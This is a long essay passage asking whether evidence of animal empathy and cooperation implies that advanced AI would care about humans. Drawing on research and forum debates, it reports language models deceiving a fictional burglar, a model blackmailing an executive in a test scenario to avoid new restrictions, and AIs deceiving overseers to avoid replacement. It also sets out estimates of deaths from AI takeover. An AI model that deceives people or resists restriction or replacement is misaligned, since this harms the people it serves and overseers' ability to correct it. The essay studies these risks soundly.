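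Millidge can explain this with his check for whether someone is a friend or an enemy, and Byrnes can explain it with evolved social drives that draw on the overlap. On either account, something other than the overlap determines whether a person feels sympathy or spite. Imagining oneself in another's place can also lead to disgust and disappointment rather than kindness, as the forum post *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind* describes.

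### Learning to value someone else's happiness

Learning could still produce lasting concern if other people's happiness regularly brought a reward, since there would be no error to correct. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that this happens in very social species, where each animal's welfare depends on the others'. Byrnes doubts that such concern would survive a change of circumstances. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he developed no lasting aversion to it and started as soon as he was old enough. Similarly, someone who was kind only because kindness was rewarded would stop being kind once the rewards ended.

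*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, by Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States that tested whether reward can teach people to value another's state of mind. *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an article by Wachtel from the researchers' university, describes the procedure. Participants watched a cartoon character in everyday situations, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what the participant had gained or lost. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants and losses for others.

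Participants who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even without rewards. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. They were more likely to choose a card it liked, or to hesitate before choosing another, even when they lost points by making the kinder choice. Wachtel describes the effect as subtle.

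The experiments show that learned concern can spread to new situations and outlast the rewards that produced it, at least for a while. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view that people promptly drop such habits. But the participants were adults who had a lifetime's experience of empathy, so although the study shows that rewards can adjust concern, it leaves open whether they could create it in a mind that had none. Some of the difference may also have come from participants who learned to associate the character's happiness with losses and therefore cared less.

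The same kind of learning could raise or lower empathy depending on who benefited, and this is the finding that matters most for the argument from animals. According to Wachtel, the researchers think it may help explain why empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success benefits the rest, and why it may be harder to form in competitive settings. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that watching a stranger react to another person's pain can also make an observer more or less empathic, depending on how the stranger reacts. An intelligent animal in a competitive world might therefore learn to enjoy its neighbours' failures. Interdependence can favour helping over many generations and may also encourage concern within a single lifetime, but the ability to learn does not guarantee that concern.

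### Using one's own brain as a template

Overlap between self and other may also depend on both having the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from potential traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template. They evolved the ability to pretend to be someone else by taking on that person's preferences and knowledge and seeing what thoughts followed. The pretence is not fully separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his or her own toe. Natural selection may then have reused the same machinery to let our ancestors think about themselves.

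An AI trained by gradient descent does not begin with a humanlike brain that it can use in this way. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn from scratch how a human reacts to a stubbed toe. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that several distinct parts of an AI might serve the functions that pain serves in us. Its model of a person in pain would then be less likely to set off whatever plays the role of pain in the AI. He offers this as an example of how a different design could lead to different results, not as proof that AI will lack empathy. His wider case against expecting kind AI also concerns the conditions of training.

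The proposal is plausible but hard to test. If rats have a simple form of empathy, it probably did not begin with the politics of early humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that its origins may long predate primates. Their account, like Millidge's, also needs to explain why the leak into our own feelings has lasted. They can answer that natural selection preserved it because it was useful. But if selection had to preserve the leak, the similarity of human brains does not fully explain empathy either.

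They may also underestimate how much an AI's model of itself can resemble its model of people. Developers train language models to play a character who talks much like a person, and a model might use the same concepts for that character as for the people in its training text. Researchers can investigate this directly by looking inside neural networks.

### Overlap between self and other in neural networks

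Simulations offer a way to separate knowing what another needs from caring about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated a pair of animals of which only one could reach food. At each step it could eat or pass food to its partner, and each animal with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy. The active animal learned by trial and error, and its reward was any reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far it was from a comfortable state. In one version it could see its partner's energy level but had no stake in it. In another, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

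*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

Animals that could see their partner's need but had no stake in it rarely passed food, while those with a stake often did. This follows partly from the rules, because an animal that only has to maintain its own energy always does best by eating the food.

Yoshida and Man also tested animals that had to infer their partner's state from its outward expressions. Each learned to read its own expressions and then applied the same code to its partner, much as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine early humans doing. In a task that required carrying food to the partner, pairs survived for an average of 342 steps when the active animal could only infer the other's state, and 2,812 when it also had a stake in that state. When it had a stake but had not learned to read expressions, they survived for 1,182. Better understanding therefore improved helping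 only in animals that already had a reason to help. The networks received information about self and partner through separate inputs, which made the two easy to tell apart, so this is not a full test of Millidge's proposal.

In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for overlap that nobody had built in. Small networks learned to play a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground and can run out of energy. Neither can get far if the other is stuck, but either can give the other energy. In one network that Wyrick examined closely, four of the 17 units in the first layer became more active when either character was in distress. One of the four was more than 14 times as active as when neither character was in distress.

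The overlap was strongest soon after a network had learned the basics of the game, then declined as its play improved. Byrnes would predict roughly this course, although Wyrick measured shared representations, not predictions of reward. In the network Wyrick examined closely, the pathway that relied almost entirely on the shared units led Frog to leap ahead to safety. Units that responded specifically to Toad's distress contributed to both pathways that led to helping. Overlap without a clear distinction between self and other seems to have produced something more like personal alarm than concern.

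The networks are not evidence of spontaneous kindness, because some of the training examples marked helping as the correct move. The game also used the same symbol for both characters' distress, so some overlap was likely from the start.

Researchers can also impose overlap and measure its effect. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave three language models a story in which a burglar named Bob asks which room contains an expensive object that the model also wants to steal. Before any extra training, the models misled Bob in 74%, 100% and 100% of cases, and asking them to be honest made almost no difference. The researchers then trained the models to process pairs of sentences more similarly when the only difference was whether the sentence was about the model or Bob. Deception fell to about 17%, 9% and 3%. On a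 separate test, the models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own with at least 95% accuracy.

This is good evidence that changing how a model represents itself and others can change its behaviour, but weaker evidence about empathy. A model that treats advising Bob like advising itself will name the room with the expensive object whether or not it cares about him. Carauleanu and colleagues also had to create the extra overlap deliberately, since whatever overlap the models had before did not stop them from lying.

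*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of a large model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words and examined dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly perpendicular directions. A reward model that had learned to respond to one speaker's emotion would therefore respond very little to the other's, which makes accidental spillover less likely.

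However, both sets of emotions had a similar internal arrangement, and neither was specific to the AI. The pattern for an emotion was much the same whether a human or the AI assistant was speaking, and stayed similar when the researchers replaced both speakers with generic characters. This counts against the idea that an AI must model itself and humans in completely different formats, at least for a language model and the character it plays.

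Shared emotion concepts can also contribute to harmful behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave an earlier version of the model a fictional scenario in which it could avoid new restrictions by blackmailing an executive. Blackmail became more common when they strengthened the model's representation of desperation and less common when they strengthened its representation of calm.

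## Whom animals care about, and whether that would include humans

Even if the evidence from animals showed that intelligence tends to produce concern for others, people would still need to know whether an AI's concern would extend to them. Humans would be weaker than a superintelligent AI, unrelated to it, very unlike it and perhaps unable to offer it anything in return. Animals rarely help others that meet all four conditions.

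### Who gets the help

In most of the experiments and observations, animals helped relatives, mates, friends or members of their own group. Even Peony, the arthritic chimpanzee, lived in the same group as her unrelated helper. This is roughly what one would expect if helping depends on kinship or returned favours, since a stranger that cannot repay offers neither benefit.

Relationships matter even among animals that live together. In an experiment at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda, chimpanzees were more reluctant to take food from a close friend than from other companions, according to the Korean newspaper article *침팬지도 친구 먹이는 덜 빼앗는다…우정이 이기심 억제* (이, 2026).

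Chimpanzees can kill those outside their group. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the permanent split of the largest known group of wild chimpanzees, at Ngogo in Uganda. According to *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (University of Arizona, 2026), the group held together for the first two decades of research, began to polarise in 2015 and had divided in two by 2018. One side then repeatedly attacked the other, and at least 24 chimpanzees have died. A photograph published with *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) shows two males, Morton and Garrison, sitting together in 2013, when they were friends, but members of Garrison's group killed Morton in 2024.

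The males at Ngogo may have sincerely cared about one another before the split. If so, their concern depended on a relationship and ended with it. An agent can really care about its allies and still be dangerous to anyone who stops being one. This danger is different from that of Bostrom's AI, which cooperates only in order to calculate digits of pi.

Bonobos show that apes need not treat outsiders this way. They can be aggressive too, but Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that their groups form tolerant, cooperative associations without such lethal conflict. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives of broadly similar intelligence, so something other than intelligence probably explains the difference.

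### Concern that reaches further

Some animals do help outsiders. Some of the rats opened doors for strangers of another strain. Wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil adopted an infant marmoset, which belongs to a different family of monkeys. Observers have seen humpback whales interfere when killer whales attack seals.

An animal can help a member of another species without caring about it. In a story from Paris in 1908, a dog pulled a drowning child out of the Seine and received a steak as a reward. It went on rescuing children and receiving steaks until people noticed that it was pushing the children in. The story may be exaggerated, but it illustrates helping as an instrumental goal.

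Humans provide the best evidence of wider concern. People give money to strangers on other continents, set up nature reserves and nurse injured hedgehogs. The recipients are unlikely to repay them, and hedgehogs are not much like people. But people also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year for food, so whether we would want an AI to treat us as we treat animals depends on which animals we mean.

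A common explanation is that wider concern is a misfiring of narrower instincts such as parental care. These instincts have crude triggers, which is why a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick. Humpback whales may respond to the sounds of hunting killer whales because those sounds can mean danger to their own calves. If so, a seal they rescue benefits only incidentally from a defence that evolved to protect calves.

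Humans who help other animals often know what they are helping, although the word "misfiring" can suggest that they have made a mistake. Someone who nurses a hedgehog knows that it is not a baby. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly points out that people can tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the weak, yet care a little about all of them. However, knowing the facts does not always stop a feeling. People enjoy artificial sweeteners even when they know that the drink contains no sugar.

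How concern arose doesn't affect whether it is sincere, but it matters more for predicting what an AI would care about. If human kindness to animals is parental care extended beyond its original target, a mind without parental instincts could not develop kindness in that way. It might have other dispositions that extend similarly, since developers select AI systems for doing things that people like. But concern set off by crude cues is also uneven. People sympathize more with pandas than with eels, and an AI whose concern arose by accident might respond to features that humans lack.

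### Could a tiny amount of kindness be enough?

Even weak concern for humans might be enough to keep an AI from killing them all. Christiano made this case in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a forum post in which Nate Soares argued that an AI will not automatically value a future where many kinds of beings flourish. Christiano accepted that such values are not guaranteed, but he objected to the impression that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

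He used "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring whether the weak agents that already exist get what they want. Even a very small amount could matter, because an AI that controlled vast resources could spare humanity while giving up little of what it otherwise wanted. He argued that humans have some of this kindness. People kill cows when it helps them achieve something else, but not for arbitrarily small reasons, and he thought humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak agents. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found it surprising to be so confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know well.

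One might object that we chose to ask about kindness because humans are kind. Humans also like art, but it would be foolish to conclude that AI probably will too, since we only thought to ask about art because we like it. Christiano replied that kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species was kind. Our kindness therefore did not determine which question we asked, and he saw no other obvious selection effect.

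The reply deals with that bias, but humans are still a single sample, and one drawn from evolved minds. Christiano answered that theories about which minds are likely to be kind are even weaker evidence, so even one observation should count for a good deal. This is a fair criticism of near certainty that AI will be unkind, but it gives much less reason to think that AI is likely to be kind.

The two sides also disagreed about what a list of causes implies. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky had named about ten circumstances that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others, and had concluded that other minds would be unlikely to become kind in the same way. Christiano thought a long list made kindness in other minds more likely. If ten independent causes each add a random amount of kindness, the average total is ten times that of one cause,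 but the typical spread is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Relative to the average, kindness would therefore vary about a third as much as with a single cause.

This averaging works only if each cause adds some kindness on its own. If a mind needed all ten causes to be kind, and each had an even chance of being present, only one mind in 1,024 would be kind. The animal evidence gives Christiano some support, because cooperative breeding seems to encourage giving without being necessary for it, but that evidence concerns giving within a group. The averaging also assumes that an AI would have comparable causes of its own. If it lacked all ten for the same reason, such as never having lived in a group, they would not average out.

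Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped human feelings while our ancestors were much less capable than we are. It might eventually have removed our kindness if it had kept shaping us as strongly once we were clever. Developers, by contrast, continue training AI systems as those systems become more capable. He thought this difference would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

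### Caring in the right way

Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense at all. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but if the same money could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship, he would spend it on that instead. On this view, humans who care about other creatures also want to improve them, and an AI that cared about humans might also want to improve them. Another commenter in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* hated factory farming and would spend a large share of their resources to end it, but would not mind a future with no chickens.

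Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, because they also dislike suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them first. An AI might also grant every human wish, including the first wish for everyone to die, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations rather than predictions. They argue that an AI could care slightly about humans in many ways, few of which would be good for us.

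Christiano answered that ordinary kindness is not so hard to get right, because a kind person who found that an animal hated the proposed help would try something else. In his view, respect for others usually includes respect for their autonomy, so a helper can avoid killing someone without a complete theory of what that person would want after ideal reflection. Soares worried more about a series of changes, each acceptable to the people involved, that led to an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

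The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of concern niceness. In his account, a nice agent responds directly to other agents' preferences and gives them some weight for their own sake. For such an agent, the fact that aliens do not want to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. This is different from wanting the universe to contain as much of some good thing as possible. A powerful agent that wanted only to maximise pleasure might kill everyone, because it could use their atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently.

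Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of people whose main wish is to spend their own money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but a tolerant society would leave them alone. Being nice to people therefore does not require approving of what they want. It also does not require giving every preference equal weight, since Carlsmith thinks that a view on which only preferences count gives the wrong answer about sadists. He leaves open whether AIs will be nice in this way.

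The AI case requires an agent to respect preferences it does not share. Most of the animal experiments test something easier. A magpie that delivers food is giving its companions something it would like to eat itself, so it could succeed without recognising that others may want different things. Handing over a tool that only the partner can use comes closer, as does helping a member of another species, but there is the least evidence for these cases.

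Some critics reply that having to give up very little is not a reason to help. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting all the Sun's energy would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion by letting Earth have its sunlight. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, a request Arnault would refuse.

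The comparison is effective against anyone who thinks an AI would spare us merely because doing so would take few resources. But refusing to give a stranger $77 is very different from killing the stranger to gain $77, and most people who would do the first would never do the second. A contributor to the discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring* similarly argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Neither example settles whether an AI would share that reluctance, which is the question in dispute.

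A little caring could also be unwelcome to humans. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI that inherited a trace of kindness would not also inherit a trace of spite, or of pleasure in power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He had argued only against the claim that it would be indifferent to us.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that a trace of kindness would keep its meaning as an AI became far more capable and revised its concepts. He compared such kindness to earlier people's concern for gods and plant spirits, which later generations did not exactly reject but no longer knew how to apply. Another commenter replied that an AI with some kindness would steer its own development towards something recognisably kind. That seems right, but the AI would judge by its own idea of kindness, and Habryka expected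 people to find the result horrifying even if the AI did not.

The participants gave several probabilities, which are easy to misread because they refer to different events:

- Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.
- Soares was unsure whether to go above 90% in his view that an AI's way of caring would leave people dead. After the exchange, he gave at least a one in 1,000 chance to the idea that an AI might keep humans but alter them.
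- One commenter guessed that there was a 90% chance that the first superintelligent AI systems would have no kindness at all. The same commenter and Christiano both attributed to Yudkowsky a guess of about 5% for kindness in evolved aliens.

Ryan Greenblatt later gave more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and roughly a 20% chance that such a motivation would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were competing too fiercely to act on it. He therefore puts the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough at around 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After adding other dangers, including deaths in the takeover itself, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

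The 85% includes AIs that would keep humans alive because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it, so it is not an estimate of kindness alone. A commenter on Redwood Research's post put the chance of the same small motivation at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that an AI would care because of preferences it acquired in training at only about 1%. These are all guesses, and nobody derived them from animal behaviour. But they show that someone can deny that extinction is nearly certain and still think an AI takeover would be a catastrophe.

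### Does reasoning widen concern?

If instincts are too narrow to include us, perhaps reasoning could extend them. The philosopher Peter Singer argues for something like this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepts that altruism began as helping relatives and returning favours. But when people have to justify their conduct to others, they can't just say that it benefits them, because no one else need accept that reason. They have to appeal to principles that apply to everyone in the group, and the same reasoning then makes it hard to justify limiting those principles to the group. Singer thinks this helps explain how concern spread from family and tribe to other nations and races, and why it should extend to animals.

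This is a stronger version of Darwin's claim that simple reasoning extends sympathy to people we have never met. It gives intelligence a specific role, which is a reason to expect a more capable mind to care about more beings. Human history partly fits this view. Many people now accept obligations to strangers that their ancestors would have denied, although trade, prosperity and political struggle may explain much of the change.

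Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replies that people could rely on this process to make AI safe only if three premises were all true:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can discover which are true.
2. The true ones would be good for humans if AIs applied them.
3. AIs that knew them would act on them.

Even someone who gave each of the three premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give only about a 51% chance to all three being true.

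Hendrycks grants that moral truths might exist but doubts that they would necessarily favour us. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that used less space and energy. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or deceive people but not care whether they flourished. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of society as though they did not know what their position in it would be. Hendrycks points out that people who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow, and an AI might leave humans out in the same way.

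The third premise is most closely connected to the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom allows that moral facts might not motivate a superb reasoner. Humans show a milder form of this when they believe they should give more to charity or eat less meat but don't, as many people do.

Singer's argument depends less on moral truths than Hendrycks's list suggests, because a demand for consistency could widen concern even if there were no moral facts to discover. But the demand has force only for an agent that already cares about some others or needs to justify itself to them. A human who wants to be treated fairly can feel that they should treat others fairly too. An AI that cared only about paperclips could ignore everyone's interests without contradicting itself, and if it were powerful enough, nobody could make it justify its actions.

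People's treatment of animals also suggests that reasoning ability does not determine how widely a person's concern extends. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza accepted that animals have feelings, but held that people may use them as they please. Singer reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though both were exceptionally good at reasoning.

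## Whether AI training contains the conditions that produced animal prosociality

If reasoning does not widen concern by itself, an AI's concern for people would have to come from its training. In animals, the main sources of concern seem to be kinship, parental care, returned favours and dependence on a partner or group. AI training need not copy these exactly, as long as it rewards real concern for others more than indifference or pretence.

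### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection and gradient descent both change a system's internal workings based on the results of its behaviour, and neither favours kindness unless kindness improves those results. They differ in what they change and in what counts as a good result. The table compares a social animal with a language model.

| | Natural selection in a social animal | Training a language model |
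|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | Every parameter of one network |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring, the animal's own or its relatives' | Accurate prediction of text, then high ratings or completed tasks |
| Relatives | Siblings, cousins and others that share genes | Copies and related models, whose success usually earns the network nothing |
| Dependants | Young that die without care | None, though users ask for help |
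| Repeated partners | The same companions for years | Mostly separate conversations and tasks |
| Rivals | Other animals that want the same food or mates | Usually none during training, but competing products afterwards |

In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares regard the training material as the most obvious difference between AI training and human evolution. Language models learn from text and artificial tasks, while our ancestors had to find mates and allies in small bands. Developers could try to imitate those conditions by training AI systems in artificial tribes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail, partly because biologists probably don't yet know every cause of human friendship, and partly because gradient descent could solve the same social problems in another way.

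They also think the size of the genome matters. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, which would fill roughly 750 megabytes. The parameters of a language model such as Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. The genome has no room for complete instructions on when lying is safe, and our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to work that out for themselves. Genes that made animals real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends. A large network has room for a huge number of separate habits, so gradient descent could train it to seem friendly in each kind of conversation without any general concern behind it.

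This is a good reason to expect different results from the two processes, but it does not show that real concern is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is also biased towards simple solutions, though less strongly. They do not estimate how strong that bias would have to be for caring about people to be easier to learn than thousands of separate ways of seeming to care.

The forum post *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* objects to using evolution as a model for how AI systems gain abilities, and compares evolution with the learning an animal does within its lifetime. If training is more like that learning, developers' choices of network design, data and reward take the place of genes. AI systems would still not care about others by default, since on Byrnes's account people learn to care only because their genes give them social drives. But developers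 could try to build in such drives themselves, without evolution.

### Kinship and dependants

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) considers what would happen if natural selection acted on AI systems. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to supply the variation, inheritance and differences in success that selection needs. He argues that the mechanisms behind animal altruism would then encourage AIs to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

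Altruism of this kind does not require intelligence. Hendrycks notes that in some bacteria that live in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself, which provides nitrogen for the others. This altruism depends on how closely the altruist is related to those it helps. Two copies of an AI model are more alike than any siblings, so if Hamilton's rule applied to them with a relatedness of 1, selection would favour helping a copy whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. An AI and a human have a relatedness of zero. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

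Kinship has no such effect in an ordinary training run, because gradient descent adjusts one network according to its own errors, and no population of relatives competes to reproduce. Developers can, however, design an objective that has the same effect as relatedness.

Suppose two AI agents train together, and at each step either can help the other. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives its partner *b*. If the first agent helps with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first agent's average reward is *bq* − *cp*. Any increase in *p* lowers this reward, so training makes the agent help less and less until it stops, however large *b* is. Now suppose the developers add a share *s* of the partner's reward to the agent's own. Its average reward becomes

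(*bq* − *cp*) + *s*(*bp* − *cq*)

An increase in *p* now costs *c* but brings in *sb*, so training makes the agent more helpful if

*sb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with *s* in place of relatedness. If helping takes 0.3 from the helper and gives the partner 1, a share of 1/2 (the relatedness of full siblings) is enough, but a share of 1/8 (that of first cousins) is not. Yoshida and Man's simulated animals fit the same pattern, passing food once half of their partner's need counted as their own.

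An animal's relatedness follows from its ancestry, but developers can choose *s*, and they could choose to count people's welfare. Welfare is hard to measure, though. In a simulation, the computer already has the partner's reward as a number. Nobody has such a number for how well a person's life is going, so developers have to use substitutes such as ratings.

The comparison with parental care also fails here. A user who asks an AI for help is a little like a young animal begging for food, and post-training rewards the AI for responding well. But a parent's genes spread only if its young survive, so it cannot succeed by merely looking devoted. In post-training, the reward often depends on whether a rater approves of an answer, and a rater cannot always tell a helpful answer from one that only looks helpful. An AI that pretends to be concerned can therefore be rewarded as much as one that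 is. Appearances matter less when developers can check the outcome, for example by running a program the AI has written, but a working program is little evidence that the AI cares about the person who wanted it.

### Returned favours and competing groups

An animal can gain by helping an unrelated partner if *wb* > *c*, where *w* is the chance that the two will meet again, *b* is the benefit of being helped, and *c* is what the helper loses by helping. Most AI training tasks are separate, so *w* is close to zero for any particular partner. Deployed systems that remember their users are closer to the animal case. People can also benefit these systems, or at least the companies behind them, by returning as satisfied customers.

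Hendrycks expects AIs to keep exchanging favours with humans only while humans are useful to them. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of benefit by helping a person and gains 3 when the person helps in return. Helping then benefits the AI on average if the chance of meeting again is above one in three. If the AI becomes so capable that human help is worth only 0.5 to it, helping leaves it worse off even if they are certain to meet again. Hendrycks remarks that people often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to give back. AIs could still exchange favours among themselves.

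His argument is convincing about agents that help only for a return. But he also says reciprocity can rest on habit or instinct instead of calculation, and a habit can outlast the reason for it. An AI that learned to treat people well while it needed them might continue to do so afterwards, unless further training removed the habit. Christiano's worry about developers who keep training AI systems as those systems become more capable applies here too.

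Reputation is another reason to behave well, and it has a fairly close counterpart in the market for AI. Customers have reason to avoid a system known for cheating other people, even if it has never cheated them. But people can respond only to conduct they discover, so reputation does less to restrain an AI that is better at hiding misconduct.

Competition between groups can favour members that make sacrifices for the group. AI systems work in teams, and the companies that use them compete. Hendrycks argues that a group of AIs and humans would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans added something of value. He also warns, citing chimpanzees, that competition between groups encourages kindness within a group and viciousness towards other groups. The killings at Ngogo are consistent with that pattern.

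For now, people own the computers that AI systems run on and decide which systems to keep, so no group of AIs can do without people. This gives AIs and the companies that make them a reason to cooperate with people, but it does not give AIs a reason to care about people for their own sake.

### Are AI systems more like dogs than wild animals?

All of this assumes that AI systems will evolve much as wild animals do, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit features and differ in success, which satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection. Dog breeding satisfies it too, yet it has produced animals that are far from ruthless, because breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression and have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people.

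Biologists usually distinguish domesticated animals from wild ones by whether humans control their reproduction. By this test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Companies also borrow freely from one another's designs, so AI systems do not form the clearly separated family lines on which natural selection works best.

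Hendrycks would answer that competition can override what people want. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so the company that uses it may do better. As competition pushes people to hand over more decisions to AI, the least restrained systems would spread even if nobody wanted that.

Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its designers understand it less. But traditional plant breeders did not understand genes either, and sometimes produced poisonous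 potatoes by accident. Poor understanding, they argue, does not turn selection by people into the blind kind that favours selfishness.

Domestication is a better comparison for AI development so far, but it offers limited comfort. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because it depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become very dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power.

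Domestication also does not explain how concern for others could begin. Dogs descend from wolves, which already lived in groups and cared for their young, so breeders could strengthen or redirect existing social feelings. A neural network has no such ancestry, so selecting it for usefulness could produce a very useful system that cares about nobody, unless it gets social feelings from another source, such as human writing.

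A clever system might also deceive people by behaving well only while they are deciding whether to keep it. *The Selfish Machine* calls this worry potentially circular, since an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. That answers the claim that selection would create selfishness, but it doesn't rule out deception by an AI that isn't selfish. Bostrom's AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi has no selfish instincts, but it would still have reason to deceive people who might replace it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set this argument aside.

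### Other ways to solve the same problems

Even if AI training presented the same social problems that our ancestors faced, AI systems might solve them without becoming kind. Soares argues this in *niceness is unnatural*, responding to people who expect a young mind to absorb kindness if it is trained among other agents and rewarded for getting on with them. Supporters of that view can point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, which suggests that sincere concern is hard to fake and gives people an advantage.

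Soares replies that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making it easier to form alliances, and that other traits could also make alliances easier. An agent could build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merge completely with a potential ally. Miller and colleagues' AGI is a similar case. It would gain by visibly rewriting its goals so that it disliked breaking promises, which would make it trustworthy without making it fond of anyone.

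He also thinks human kindness depends on many details that could have turned out differently. An agent that partly adopts other agents' goals must settle how much weight to give those goals, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating to notice and how to guard against people who exploit it. Different answers could produce something we would not recognise as kindness. For example, we know to watch for the ways power corrupts people, but it might corrupt an AI in ways we would not think to look for.

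Finally, a kind AI might reflect on its kindness and abandon it. Suppose its concern operates only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. On noticing this, the AI could extend the concern to people it cannot see, or decide the concern was a mistake and discard it. It might also conclude from game theory that kindness was only a tool and replace it with something more efficient. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and who gives it up after thinking it over. An AI with a slight doubt about kindness might give up kindness in the same way.

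Yudkowsky and Soares restated the position in 2025. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes kindness as contingent on our biology and ancestry. It suggests that our ancestors' limited ability to deceive one another and to keep close track of who was related to whom may have mattered. *Human Values Are Contingent* describes hypothetical aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. They might have evolved one level of concern for a relative who shared 50% of their genes and another for one who shared 12.5%, with no general warmth that could spread to strangers.

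If this is right, greater intelligence at the wrong time could make concern narrower, and some of our kindness comes from mistakes a cleverer species would not have made, like the reed warbler's care for a cuckoo chick. But the aliens are imaginary, so the example shows only that such a history is conceivable.

Several people who commented on Soares's post accepted parts of his case but thought he had gone too far. One objected to the title, arguing that niceness occurs often and reliably in nature, and suggested "contingent" instead of "unnatural". The experiments with cooperatively breeding monkeys and birds give this some support, since concern for others, or at least a readiness to feed them, seems to recur under the right conditions. But this is evidence about what those conditions can produce, and AI training has few of them.

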